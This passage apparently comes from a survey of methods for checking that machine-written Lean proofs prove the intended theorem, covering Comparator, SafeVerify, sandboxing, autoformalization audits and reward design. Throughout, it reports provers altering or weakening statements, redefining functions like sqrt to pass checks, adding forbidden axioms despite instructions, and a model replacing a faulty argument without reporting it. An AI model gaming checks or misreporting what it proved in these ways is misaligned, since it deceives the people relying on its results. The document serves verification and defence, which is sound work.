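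A syntax tree shows which names a statement uses but not what those names refer to in Lean. The developers based their list of nine cheating patterns on a prover that had already learned to cheat, so the list may be incomplete. A strict comparison of trees can also reject a statement that means the same thing but is written differently, such as `x > 0` in place of `0 < x`.

### Comparing expanded statements

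Before Lean checks a theorem, it expands the statement. It replaces notation with the functions it stands for, fills in types that the author left out, and works out the full name of everything the statement mentions. The kernel receives only the expanded version, so comparing expanded versions is much closer to comparing meanings than comparing the source text is.

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a changed statement caught by verify_proof, a tool in Axiom Math's online service for Lean, also called AXLE. The theorem to prove is `sqrt 4 = 4`, which is false for the ordinary square root. The submitted file defines its own `sqrt`, which returns its input unchanged, so the theorem becomes trivial to prove. The submitted theorem has the expected wording, but after expansion it refers to `hack.sqrt` instead of Mathlib's square root. The tool rejects the submission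 and prints both versions.

*SafeVerify*, an older open-source program, compares two compiled Lean files, one from the benchmark and one from the solver. For every declaration in the benchmark's file, the solver's file must have one with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same body, unless the benchmark left them for the solver to complete. SafeVerify then rechecks the submission with the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms.

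SafeVerify trusts the files that a submission imports. It also receives the official statement and the submission already compiled, so whoever runs it has to protect all of these files. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, describes one way to do this. The testers compile the official statement in isolation and store the result where the prover can't reach it. They compile each submission in a fresh sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can do) with no network access and with libraries that the submission can't modify.

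### Comparator step by step

Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. The person posing a problem writes a trusted file, `Challenge.lean`, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver supplies `Solution.lean`, which states the same theorem and proves it. A settings file names the theorem and lists the axioms that the proof may use. According to its documentation, *Comparator* then takes these steps:

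1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox.
2. It exports the compiled challenge, again in a sandbox, so that it can read the declarations without loading the compiled file itself. A hostile compiled file could attack a program that loads it.
3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files. It also compares some basic declarations that have a special meaning for the kernel.
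5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It passes the solution's declarations to the Lean kernel to check from scratch. A second, independently written kernel called Nanoda can check them too.

In the example about primes, Comparator's fourth step goes from the theorem to `IsPrime`, then to divisibility and everything else `IsPrime` depends on. If the solver has changed `∀ d` to `∃ d`, the two definitions of `IsPrime` differ and Comparator rejects the solution. It doesn't compare anything that only the proof uses, so the solver can add any number of lemmas and definitions there.

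If all the steps succeed, Comparator guarantees that the theorem has the same statement as in the challenge, uses only the permitted axioms and has a proof that the kernel accepts. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The challenge's imports and the project's settings are trustworthy.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or another untrusted file, in the same place. Compiling Lean code can run programs, which might change the challenge file.
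- The sandbox and the export program work correctly.
- The person running Comparator isn't using an account with special privileges.
- The kernel is correct or, if Nanoda is switched on, at least one of the two kernels is.

The assumption that the kernel rejects false proofs has failed in the past. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 list kernel bugs that could let a false proof through, and some of them affected Comparator when it ran without a second kernel.

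Comparator also can't check whether the challenge expresses what its author meant. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system for competition problems that uses Comparator to check proofs and a separate reviewing agent to catch cases where the solver has misunderstood a problem. If the challenge has a definition hole, someone also has to judge the solver's answer.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) shows how a benchmark can meet the assumptions about tampering. The benchmark has 68 open problems, and a model solves one by proving or disproving it in Lean. The model works in one container, an isolated computing environment, where it can edit anything, including its copies of Mathlib and the statement. Only the source code of its solution leaves that container. Comparator runs in a second container with clean copies of everything, so the model's edits to its own copies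 have no effect.

The best of the five models, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none. With scores this low, even one wrongly accepted proof would badly distort the result.

### A fixed bridge between the proof and the official statement

The benchmark *Lean Eval* uses Comparator with three files for each problem. `Challenge.lean` holds the official statement, `Submission.lean` belongs to the solver, and `Solution.lean` is a short bridge between them that the benchmark supplies. For the theorem about primes, the bridge would look roughly like this:

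```
theorem exists_prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime :=
  Submission.exists_prime_above n
```

The first line of the check repeats the official statement, and the second uses the solver's theorem as its proof. The solver can spread the work over many files, introduce new concepts and prove far more general results, but the solver's theorem must imply the official statement for every `n`. If it covers only `n < 10`, the second line doesn't compile.

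Comparator then compares the bridge with the challenge, so a definition in the solver's files can't change the meaning of the official statement unnoticed. This works even if the bridge changes, because Comparator treats it as untrusted and would detect any change to the statement there.

Solvers may import several large libraries, including one about the classification of finite simple groups, but the official statements are not allowed to. This limits how much code a reader has to trust to know what a statement means.

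The benchmark currently supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Automatic tests check that the statements compile under both, but they don't compare what the statements mean once their definitions are expanded. If Mathlib changed a definition between the two versions, solvers could be proving slightly different theorems under the same name. Each result records the versions used, so someone could trace such a difference later.

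Lean's public leaderboard for the benchmark shows the official statement of each solved problem, so a visitor can see what a system proved without opening its code. The leading system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264 problems.

### What the rejections measure

*Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, December 2025) gives early figures on how many compiling proofs fail a strict check. Models wrote the proofs for problems from several benchmarks.

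| Model | Solutions that compiled | Passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

Of Claude Opus 4.5's solutions that compiled, 13% failed SafeVerify. Patel reports that most of these failures came from `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code. A proof that uses it relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and Lean records this as an extra axiom, which SafeVerify doesn't allow. The 13% is therefore not the rate at which the model altered statements.

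Many of these uses were harmless, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In one Putnam problem, the task was to show that the number of pairs of sets with a certain property is 17,711, and the model had the computer count them all. This avoids the mathematics the contest was meant to test but leaves the statement unchanged. Patel adds that the models could easily have been told to avoid the tactic. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally added axioms despite an instruction not to.

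Newer figures also don't separate rejections for altered statements from rejections for incomplete or faulty proofs. Xin and colleagues ran verify_proof, SafeVerify and Comparator on 1,000 real requests to their service. Comparator returned a result for 938 of them and matched verify_proof every time, with 58 acceptances and 880 rejections.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used two of the programs to check one model's solutions to 492 open conjectures about number sequences. SafeVerify accepted solutions to 147 conjectures and Comparator to 144. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose official Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of time or memory. The difference was not caused by the model altering statements.

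The counts from GAR and LongCat-Flash-Prover are still the most direct evidence, but both come from provers in training. Benchmarks could easily publish better figures, because verify_proof's error messages distinguish a mismatched statement from a forbidden axiom.

### Speed

Stricter checks take longer. In the test by Xin and colleagues, the median time per request was about 1 second for verify_proof, 10 seconds for SafeVerify and 96 seconds for Comparator. verify_proof is faster mainly because it doesn't have the kernel check everything a second time. Xin and colleagues found no ordinary request that verify_proof wrongly accepted, but they recommend a stricter program for code from people or systems that might deliberately attack the checker.

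The difference in speed matters most in training, where some runs score 1,024 proofs at every step. At the speeds measured on a single 16-core machine, scoring that many would take about 40 minutes with verify_proof and about 11 hours with Comparator. A training program could run verify_proof on every proof and Comparator only on the accepted ones, which made up about 6% of the requests in this test.

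### Correct proofs that fail the comparison

A strict comparison can reject a proof of the right theorem. In the discussion where Patel posted the figures, Eric Wieser pointed out that identical text can expand differently in two files. Lean sometimes creates auxiliary declarations while it processes a file, and reuses any that already exist. If an earlier part of the solver's file has created the same declaration under a different name, the two expanded statements use different names and don't match.

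Names also caused all seven disagreements between verify_proof and SafeVerify in the test by Xin and colleagues. Lean lets an author mark a helper as private to its file, and it includes the file's name in the helper's internal name. The benchmark's file and the solver's file have different names, so SafeVerify reported the benchmark's private helpers as missing, although the theorem matched. In 999 requests, verify_proof accepted 58 proofs, and SafeVerify wrongly rejected seven of them, or about one in eight.

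A line above the theorem can have a similar effect. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu explained that the developers of the prover Seed-Prover checked their final results by requiring the proved statement to equal the original once Lean had unfolded the definitions. This rejected a few good proofs, for instance when the file began with `open Classical`, a common line that affects how Lean decides whether a condition is true. The two statements were mathematically equivalent but still differed after unfolding. The team inspected these cases by hand.

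Unfolding definitions helps with simpler differences. A direct comparison treats `x > 0` and `0 < x` as different, but Lean's library defines the first as the second, so they match after unfolding. The verify_proof tool offers this more lenient comparison as an option. Neither comparison accepts every equivalent statement, because showing equivalence can require a separate proof. The solver can usually fix a false rejection by restating the official theorem word for word and deriving it from the version already proved.

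Comparator also ran out of time on 62 of the 1,000 requests, reaching no verdict within ten minutes. A benchmark that counts these as failures penalizes long proofs, which are more likely to be proofs of hard theorems.

### Writing the reference statement afterwards

Many people start using Comparator only after they have a proof. In the same forum discussion, Boris Alexeev, who works on Erdős problems with AI, was put off by the assumption that nobody has compiled the solution beforehand, because he spends a long time compiling parts of it as he works. Rute replied that it is still worth extracting the theorem into a separate challenge file afterwards and running Comparator. For the purest check, he suggested bringing the two files together on a fresh machine.

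*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) gives an example from algebra in which the challenge file is about 30 lines long and contains two definitions and the main theorem. The file imports only Mathlib, so any definition written for the main theorem has to appear in it. A mathematician can judge the file without reading the rest of the project, and Comparator confirms that the project proves exactly that theorem.

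A challenge file whose statement was copied from the finished proof can't reveal an alteration by itself, because the two files match even if the model weakened the theorem. The file is short enough to read, but somebody still has to compare its statement with the original problem. It is safer for that person to write the challenge from the original problem without looking at the model's version, because Comparator should then detect any difference in meaning.

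## Judging a statement when there is no trusted formal version

If a person describes a theorem only in words and the model writes both the Lean statement and the proof, Comparator and similar tools have no trusted formal statement to compare with the model's. A person or a program then has to judge whether the Lean statement means the same as the description.

### Why exact comparison fails

An expert could write a Lean version afterwards and compare the two, but a correct translation may not match it. Here are two correct translations of "there are infinitely many primes":

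```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime
{p : ℕ | p.Prime}.Infinite
```

Suppose one Lean statement means that there is a prime above every number, and another means that the set of primes is infinite. Each implies the other, but they remain different after Lean expands them, so Comparator would reject a proof of one as a proof of the other.

More advanced notation gives a translator more choices. The course notes *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) list several formal objects that an ordinary integral sign can stand for, including a Riemann integral, a Lebesgue integral and an antiderivative. Some of these are interchangeable in one theorem but not in another.

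Using the model's own statement as the reference avoids the mismatch, but then the comparison can't detect an error in it. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open in the form he used: every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. In outline, his deliberately wrong version is:

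```
∀ n : ℕ, 6 ≤ n → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 in Lean, so the last condition means only that p + q is at most n, although it looks like another way to write p + q = n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every n, and the proof is short.

Karazoupis planted an error in a formal statement and submitted it with a proof to the Lean project's Comparator Live, where all six kernel checks accepted the proof. Their agreement is no evidence that the statement means what was intended, since all six checked the same statement. Because the error was deliberate, the demonstration shows that such an error can pass, but not how often this happens.

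### Proving equivalence to an expert's version

If an expert's version exists, a program can try to prove that each statement implies the other. For the false Goldbach statement, the program would easily prove that the expert's version implies the submitted one, because if p + q equals n, then p + q − n is 0. It would not find a proof of the converse, which would require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

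This method can reject a correct translation, because a failure to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. The risk is greatest when the two versions use different definitions, as the Fermat project and some of the literature do for "modular" elliptic curves.

The method can also accept a wrong translation if the program can prove both theorems without using the premise. A careful check has to require the proof to use the premise, but the premise may still contribute almost nothing. The method also inherits any mistake in the expert's version.

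### What AIProver rewards

*AIProver* uses equivalence as a training signal. It takes a theorem and its proof in ordinary language and writes both in Lean. During training, a trusted Lean version is available, and the scoring program tries to prove the implication in each direction with automated tactics. The reward depends on the result and on whether the proof is finished:

| | No implication found | Implication in one direction | Both directions |
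|---|---|---|---|
| Proof unfinished | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Proof finished | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1 |

A file that doesn't compile earns at most 0.05. The range in the last cell depends on how close the proof's length is to the trusted proof's.

The paper says a matching theorem counts for more than a finished proof because a flawless proof of the wrong theorem is not useful. The scores reflect this when a theorem matches in neither direction. With a finished proof it earns 0.30, less than the 0.50 for a faithful statement with an unfinished proof. But a finished proof of a weaker theorem earns 0.60, so a model that has translated a theorem correctly and can't prove it gains 0.10 by adding a hypothesis that makes the proof work. The scoring program will usually credit the result as a one-way match, because it can derive the narrowed theorem from the original by ignoring the extra hypothesis.

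The effect on training may be small. Suppose seven attempts in a group of eight are faithful but unfinished, and the eighth proves a narrowed theorem. AIProver subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the narrowed proof has an advantage of about +0.09. With the division, it would be +2.65. Even the smaller advantage wrongly trains the model to narrow theorems more often.

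The reward is also 0.60 for a finished proof of either a weaker or a stronger theorem, although only the stronger one gives the person what they asked for. The scoring program already identifies which direction it has proved, so it could easily reward the two differently.

That information goes into a *certificate*, a report that accompanies the reward. The certificate contains Lean's error messages, the position of any `sorry` or the name of any forbidden axiom, the result of the implication test in each direction, and the ratio of the proof lengths. The model in training receives only the reward. A separate coding agent reads the certificates and rewrites the model's *harness*, the software that supplies its tools and decides when it tries again. The agent also sees earlier harnesses that did not help, so it can avoid repeating them. Training alternates between improving the harness and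 improving the model.

### Testing a statement

A statement can also be tested without an expert's version by checking whether it accepts a wrong answer. For n = 20, the condition in the false Goldbach statement accepts 3 and 3, although they add up to 6. Karazoupis checked this pair against 999,998 even numbers and found that it gave the right sum only for 6. Checking that the statement holds for n = 20 would not reveal the error, because it holds for every even n from 6 upwards. SpecRL also tests with wrong answers, measuring how many wrong outputs a program's specification excludes.

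Such tests need a condition that a computer can evaluate. A theorem about every continuous function, for example, usually has no convenient list of cases to try. Even when there are cases to try, testing only a few can miss an error that occurs only at 0 or only for very large numbers.

In *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) take a theorem from an existing Lean project, describe it in words, and ask a model to write the theorem and its proof. They then replace the original with the model's version, which passes if every later theorem that depends on it, directly or indirectly, still compiles. For example, if the task is to prove a + b = b + a and the model proves a + b = a + b, the model's theorem compiles, but a later proof that needs it to swap two terms no longer compiles.

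The benchmark has 2,206 problems from five projects, with an average of 41 later theorems each. Among 18 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate, 38.9%, although 80.3% of its theorems compiled. Textual similarity to the original was a poor predictor of whether a theorem passed. More than 70% of the theorems with the most similar text failed, and about 30% of those with the least similar text passed.

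A correct theorem can fail the test if it lists its hypotheses in a different order, because later proofs use the theorem in a particular form. The test also misses a weakened theorem if the project never needs the part that the model left out. Kim, Han and Hwang call a pass evidence, not a guarantee, and note that the test cannot apply to a theorem that nothing else depends on. This excludes the final theorem of a project, where a weakening does the most harm.

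### Asking another model

A language model can compare any Lean statement with any sentence, without needing a reference formalization or later theorems. But in tests, models' judgments have not agreed well with experts'. About three-quarters of GPT-5.2's flags in the benchmark audit were false alarms, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed some errors in the formalization gaming study.

Requiring a statement to pass several comparisons makes a model's judgement stricter. *AIProver* does this in its final test, which has 771 problems with no reference Lean statement against which to prove equivalence. 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook. Two models each compare the Lean statement with the Mizar version, then translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the English original. All four comparisons must succeed.

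The table gives the share of problems on which at least one of four attempts succeeded. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| System | Compiles | Finished proof, statement judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| AIProver's base model, original harness | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| AIProver's base model, improved harness | 84.4% | 22.6% |
| AIProver | 94.8% | 36.7% |
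| Codex alone | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code alone | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent, a rival tool | 100% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

Adding AIProver improves either coding agent's results substantially, and errors by the judges are unlikely to account for all of the improvement. The absolute figures are less certain because requiring four agreements reduces false acceptances but can reject correct translations, and because a model also wrote the English versions of the Mizar theorems.

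The result for Claude Code alone stays at 41.9% even if the judges also count statements whose proofs are unfinished. The judges therefore objected to the statement on the other problems where its file compiled. Claude Code may have mistranslated these theorems, or it may have changed statements it couldn't prove instead of leaving the proofs unfinished, but the totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

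They also don't show whether AIProver's reward caused it to narrow theorems. Among problems with a file that compiled, the share with a correct statement rose from about 34% for the base model to 41% after training, so training did not make translations less faithful overall. Counting one-way matches before and after training would be more informative.

#### An audit of Aristotle

Igor Rivin's *From 67% to 97%* (2026) examined Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle produced a complete proof that compiled for 97.6% of them, but Rivin judged only 67.3% of its formal statements correct. So for at least 30% of the problems, Aristotle proved something other than the theorem Rivin had asked for.

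One task was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number of units in exactly one way, using both pans of a scale. Aristotle proved the weaker theorem that this is possible, leaving out "in exactly one way". The result alone doesn't show whether Aristotle misread the problem or dropped the harder half. In Rivin's other two examples, Aristotle proved helper lemmas but never stated the main theorem, so these are unfinished projects rather than narrowed theorems.

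Rivin reports 97.4% accuracy for a pipeline he built, in which several models reconcile their translations. He was assessing a system he offers to the public, and his post links to the evaluations but doesn't explain how he decided which statements were correct. Independent experts would need to grade a sample, without knowing which system wrote each statement, before the 30-point difference could count as strong evidence.

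#### Meta's textbooks

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean experts who examined the results. Jack McCarthy could not find a statement in that book without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book and found that the parts Meta's system had proved were the ones already in Mathlib.

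Meta had mostly used language models to check whether the translations were faithful. The experts chose what to look at, so their comments don't give an error rate for the whole collection. Still, the contrast between 56% and 0% on the same book is strong evidence that Meta's checks were unreliable for that book.

### How much an expert has to read

That leaves reading by experts, which is also how researchers measure the other methods. Researchers disagree about how much work it takes.

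Miranda argues in *Asking the Right Question* (2026) that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to check, but the theorem is short. If Lean's kernel checks the proof, a person needs to understand only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. On this view, Lean lets people supervise arguments they could not read in full.

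Buzzard agrees on the Xena blog that a Lean expert can usually tell easily whether a statement is right, but he gives two exceptions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, contains no proof but still relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed to state the conjecture. To check the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader has to find about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions among more than 250,000 lines of imported AI-generated code.

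These examples are consistent with Miranda's comparison, since the 5,600 lines are about 2% of the imported code and reading them is much less work than reading a proof of the classification. But the examples also show that a reader can't assume a statement will be short. Its length depends largely on what the library already defines. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line because Mathlib has carefully reviewed definitions of numbers and powers. If experts review the definitions for the Hodge conjecture and add them to Mathlib, later readers won't have to repeat that work.

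Avoiding the long definitions can leave a statement underspecified. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, warns that its versions of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem are incomplete. A review in September 2026, to which Buzzard contributed, found that the properties listed in these statements do not fully determine the objects they describe. The collection now says that neither statement is a valid target for a proof until someone rewrites it.

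The same collection gives an example of an easily missed error. The official problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, offers several alternative claims, and a solver must prove one of them. A single Lean theorem that joins these claims with "or" can be proved without any fluid dynamics. Roughly speaking, one claim is that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts, and another is that they sometimes fail to exist, so one of the two must be true. The collection deliberately leaves out the combined theorem and includes a Lean proof that it is trivial.

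Experts also miss errors in short statements. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, January 2026) describes an inequality that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated into Lean for a project on prime numbers. Division of natural numbers rounds down in Lean, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. AlphaProof quickly proved the wrong inequality. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought the mistake was probably his own for not reviewing the translation carefully enough.

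Experts may reach different verdicts. In the VeriFast study, agreement was only fair among researchers who compared specifications with descriptions in words. An expert's judgement is therefore most useful when it comes with a reason others can check, such as a missing condition or a case where the two statements differ.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can stop being smooth after a finite time. It published the proof in ordinary mathematical language, along with Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with parts of the code and found that they do not match.

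They object that Lean checked a different proof from the written one, so the check can't show that the written proof is right. They have no complaint about the formal theorem, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Amprazis (2026), in *OpenAI*, an article on a Greek technology site, went further and presented the differences as casting doubt on the proof's validity.

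#### The examples

Two small examples show how such a mismatch arises. In one, the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. In the other, a correct proof about matrices became a different correct proof. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, so a model whose only goal is to get its code accepted has a reason to replace a faulty argument instead of reporting the fault.

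The clearest example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the first m derivatives of one function using derivatives of another. The paper's version uses m + 4 derivatives, whereas the closest Lean version uses m + 5. Both proofs need an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers to converge. In the paper, the terms shrink as the inverse third power of distance, which is enough for convergence in two dimensions. In the Lean proof, they shrink as the inverse fourth power, which requires an extra derivative.

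The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes control of one more derivative. In another example, a bound involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean version includes an extra quantity and its proof takes a different route, so the two bounds are hard to compare.

As with the narrower lemmas in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, these differences don't affect the main theorem. But someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, or learn from the written argument, can't rely on Lean for the four-derivative version.

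OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers. That is reasonable if "results" means the main theorems, but misleading if readers take it to include every lemma. Bastounis and colleagues recommend that written proofs accompanied by such code go through the same peer review as any others.

They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in Lemma 8.6, and it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. They had named the lemma and told the model what they suspected, so this doesn't show that a model would find such differences unprompted. It does suggest that models can help experts locate differences, which the experts can then confirm.

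#### The impossibility argument

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can guarantee faithful translation in general. Their argument uses a text that defines a number without proving that the number exists.

The text gives a polynomial p with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. It defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity is elementary algebra, but r exists only if p = 0 has no solution for some n. If there is no such n, Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the text.

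No program can always decide whether N exists when k is at least 9, even with a device that solves the halting problem by determining whether any given program eventually stops. The device could determine whether the equation has a solution for a particular n, because a search for a solution stops only if there is one. But the program would still have to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if every n had a solution, it would never finish. The paper proves that no cleverer method avoids this problem, and that more elaborate definitions make the question harder without limit.

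A Lean translation can compile even when the original text makes no sense. For example, if the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

The theorem applies to a translator that must give a definite, correct answer for every possible text, which is a much stronger requirement than translating ordinary mathematics well. A translator could say that it doesn't know whether N exists, as Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge. It could also write "N exists" as a separate claim and leave the proof as `sorry`, as it could for an open conjecture. That would make the text's hidden assumption visible without deciding whether it is true.

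The argument rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't estimate how often translators make mistakes in practice. It also doesn't show that systems which check their translations are, in the paper's words, "doomed to mistranslate". The evidence that translators are unreliable in practice comes from cases such as Meta's textbooks.

#### Making the two proofs easier to compare

*Unit* (2026), which presents a new proof checker, accepts the complaint about the Navier–Stokes code and proposes a way to make such differences easier to find. The formal proof should have one definition for each named concept in the written proof and a separate counterpart for each lemma or step, and it should use a lemma wherever the text cites it. The checker reports which lemmas and definitions the formal proof uses, so a reader can compare it with the written proof piece by piece.

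This requires a longer, more detailed written proof than mathematicians usually produce. It also doesn't establish whether a formal lemma means the same as the written one. Under this arrangement, a reader would know which Lean lemma to compare with Lemma 8.6, but would still have to notice that one uses four extra derivatives and the other five.
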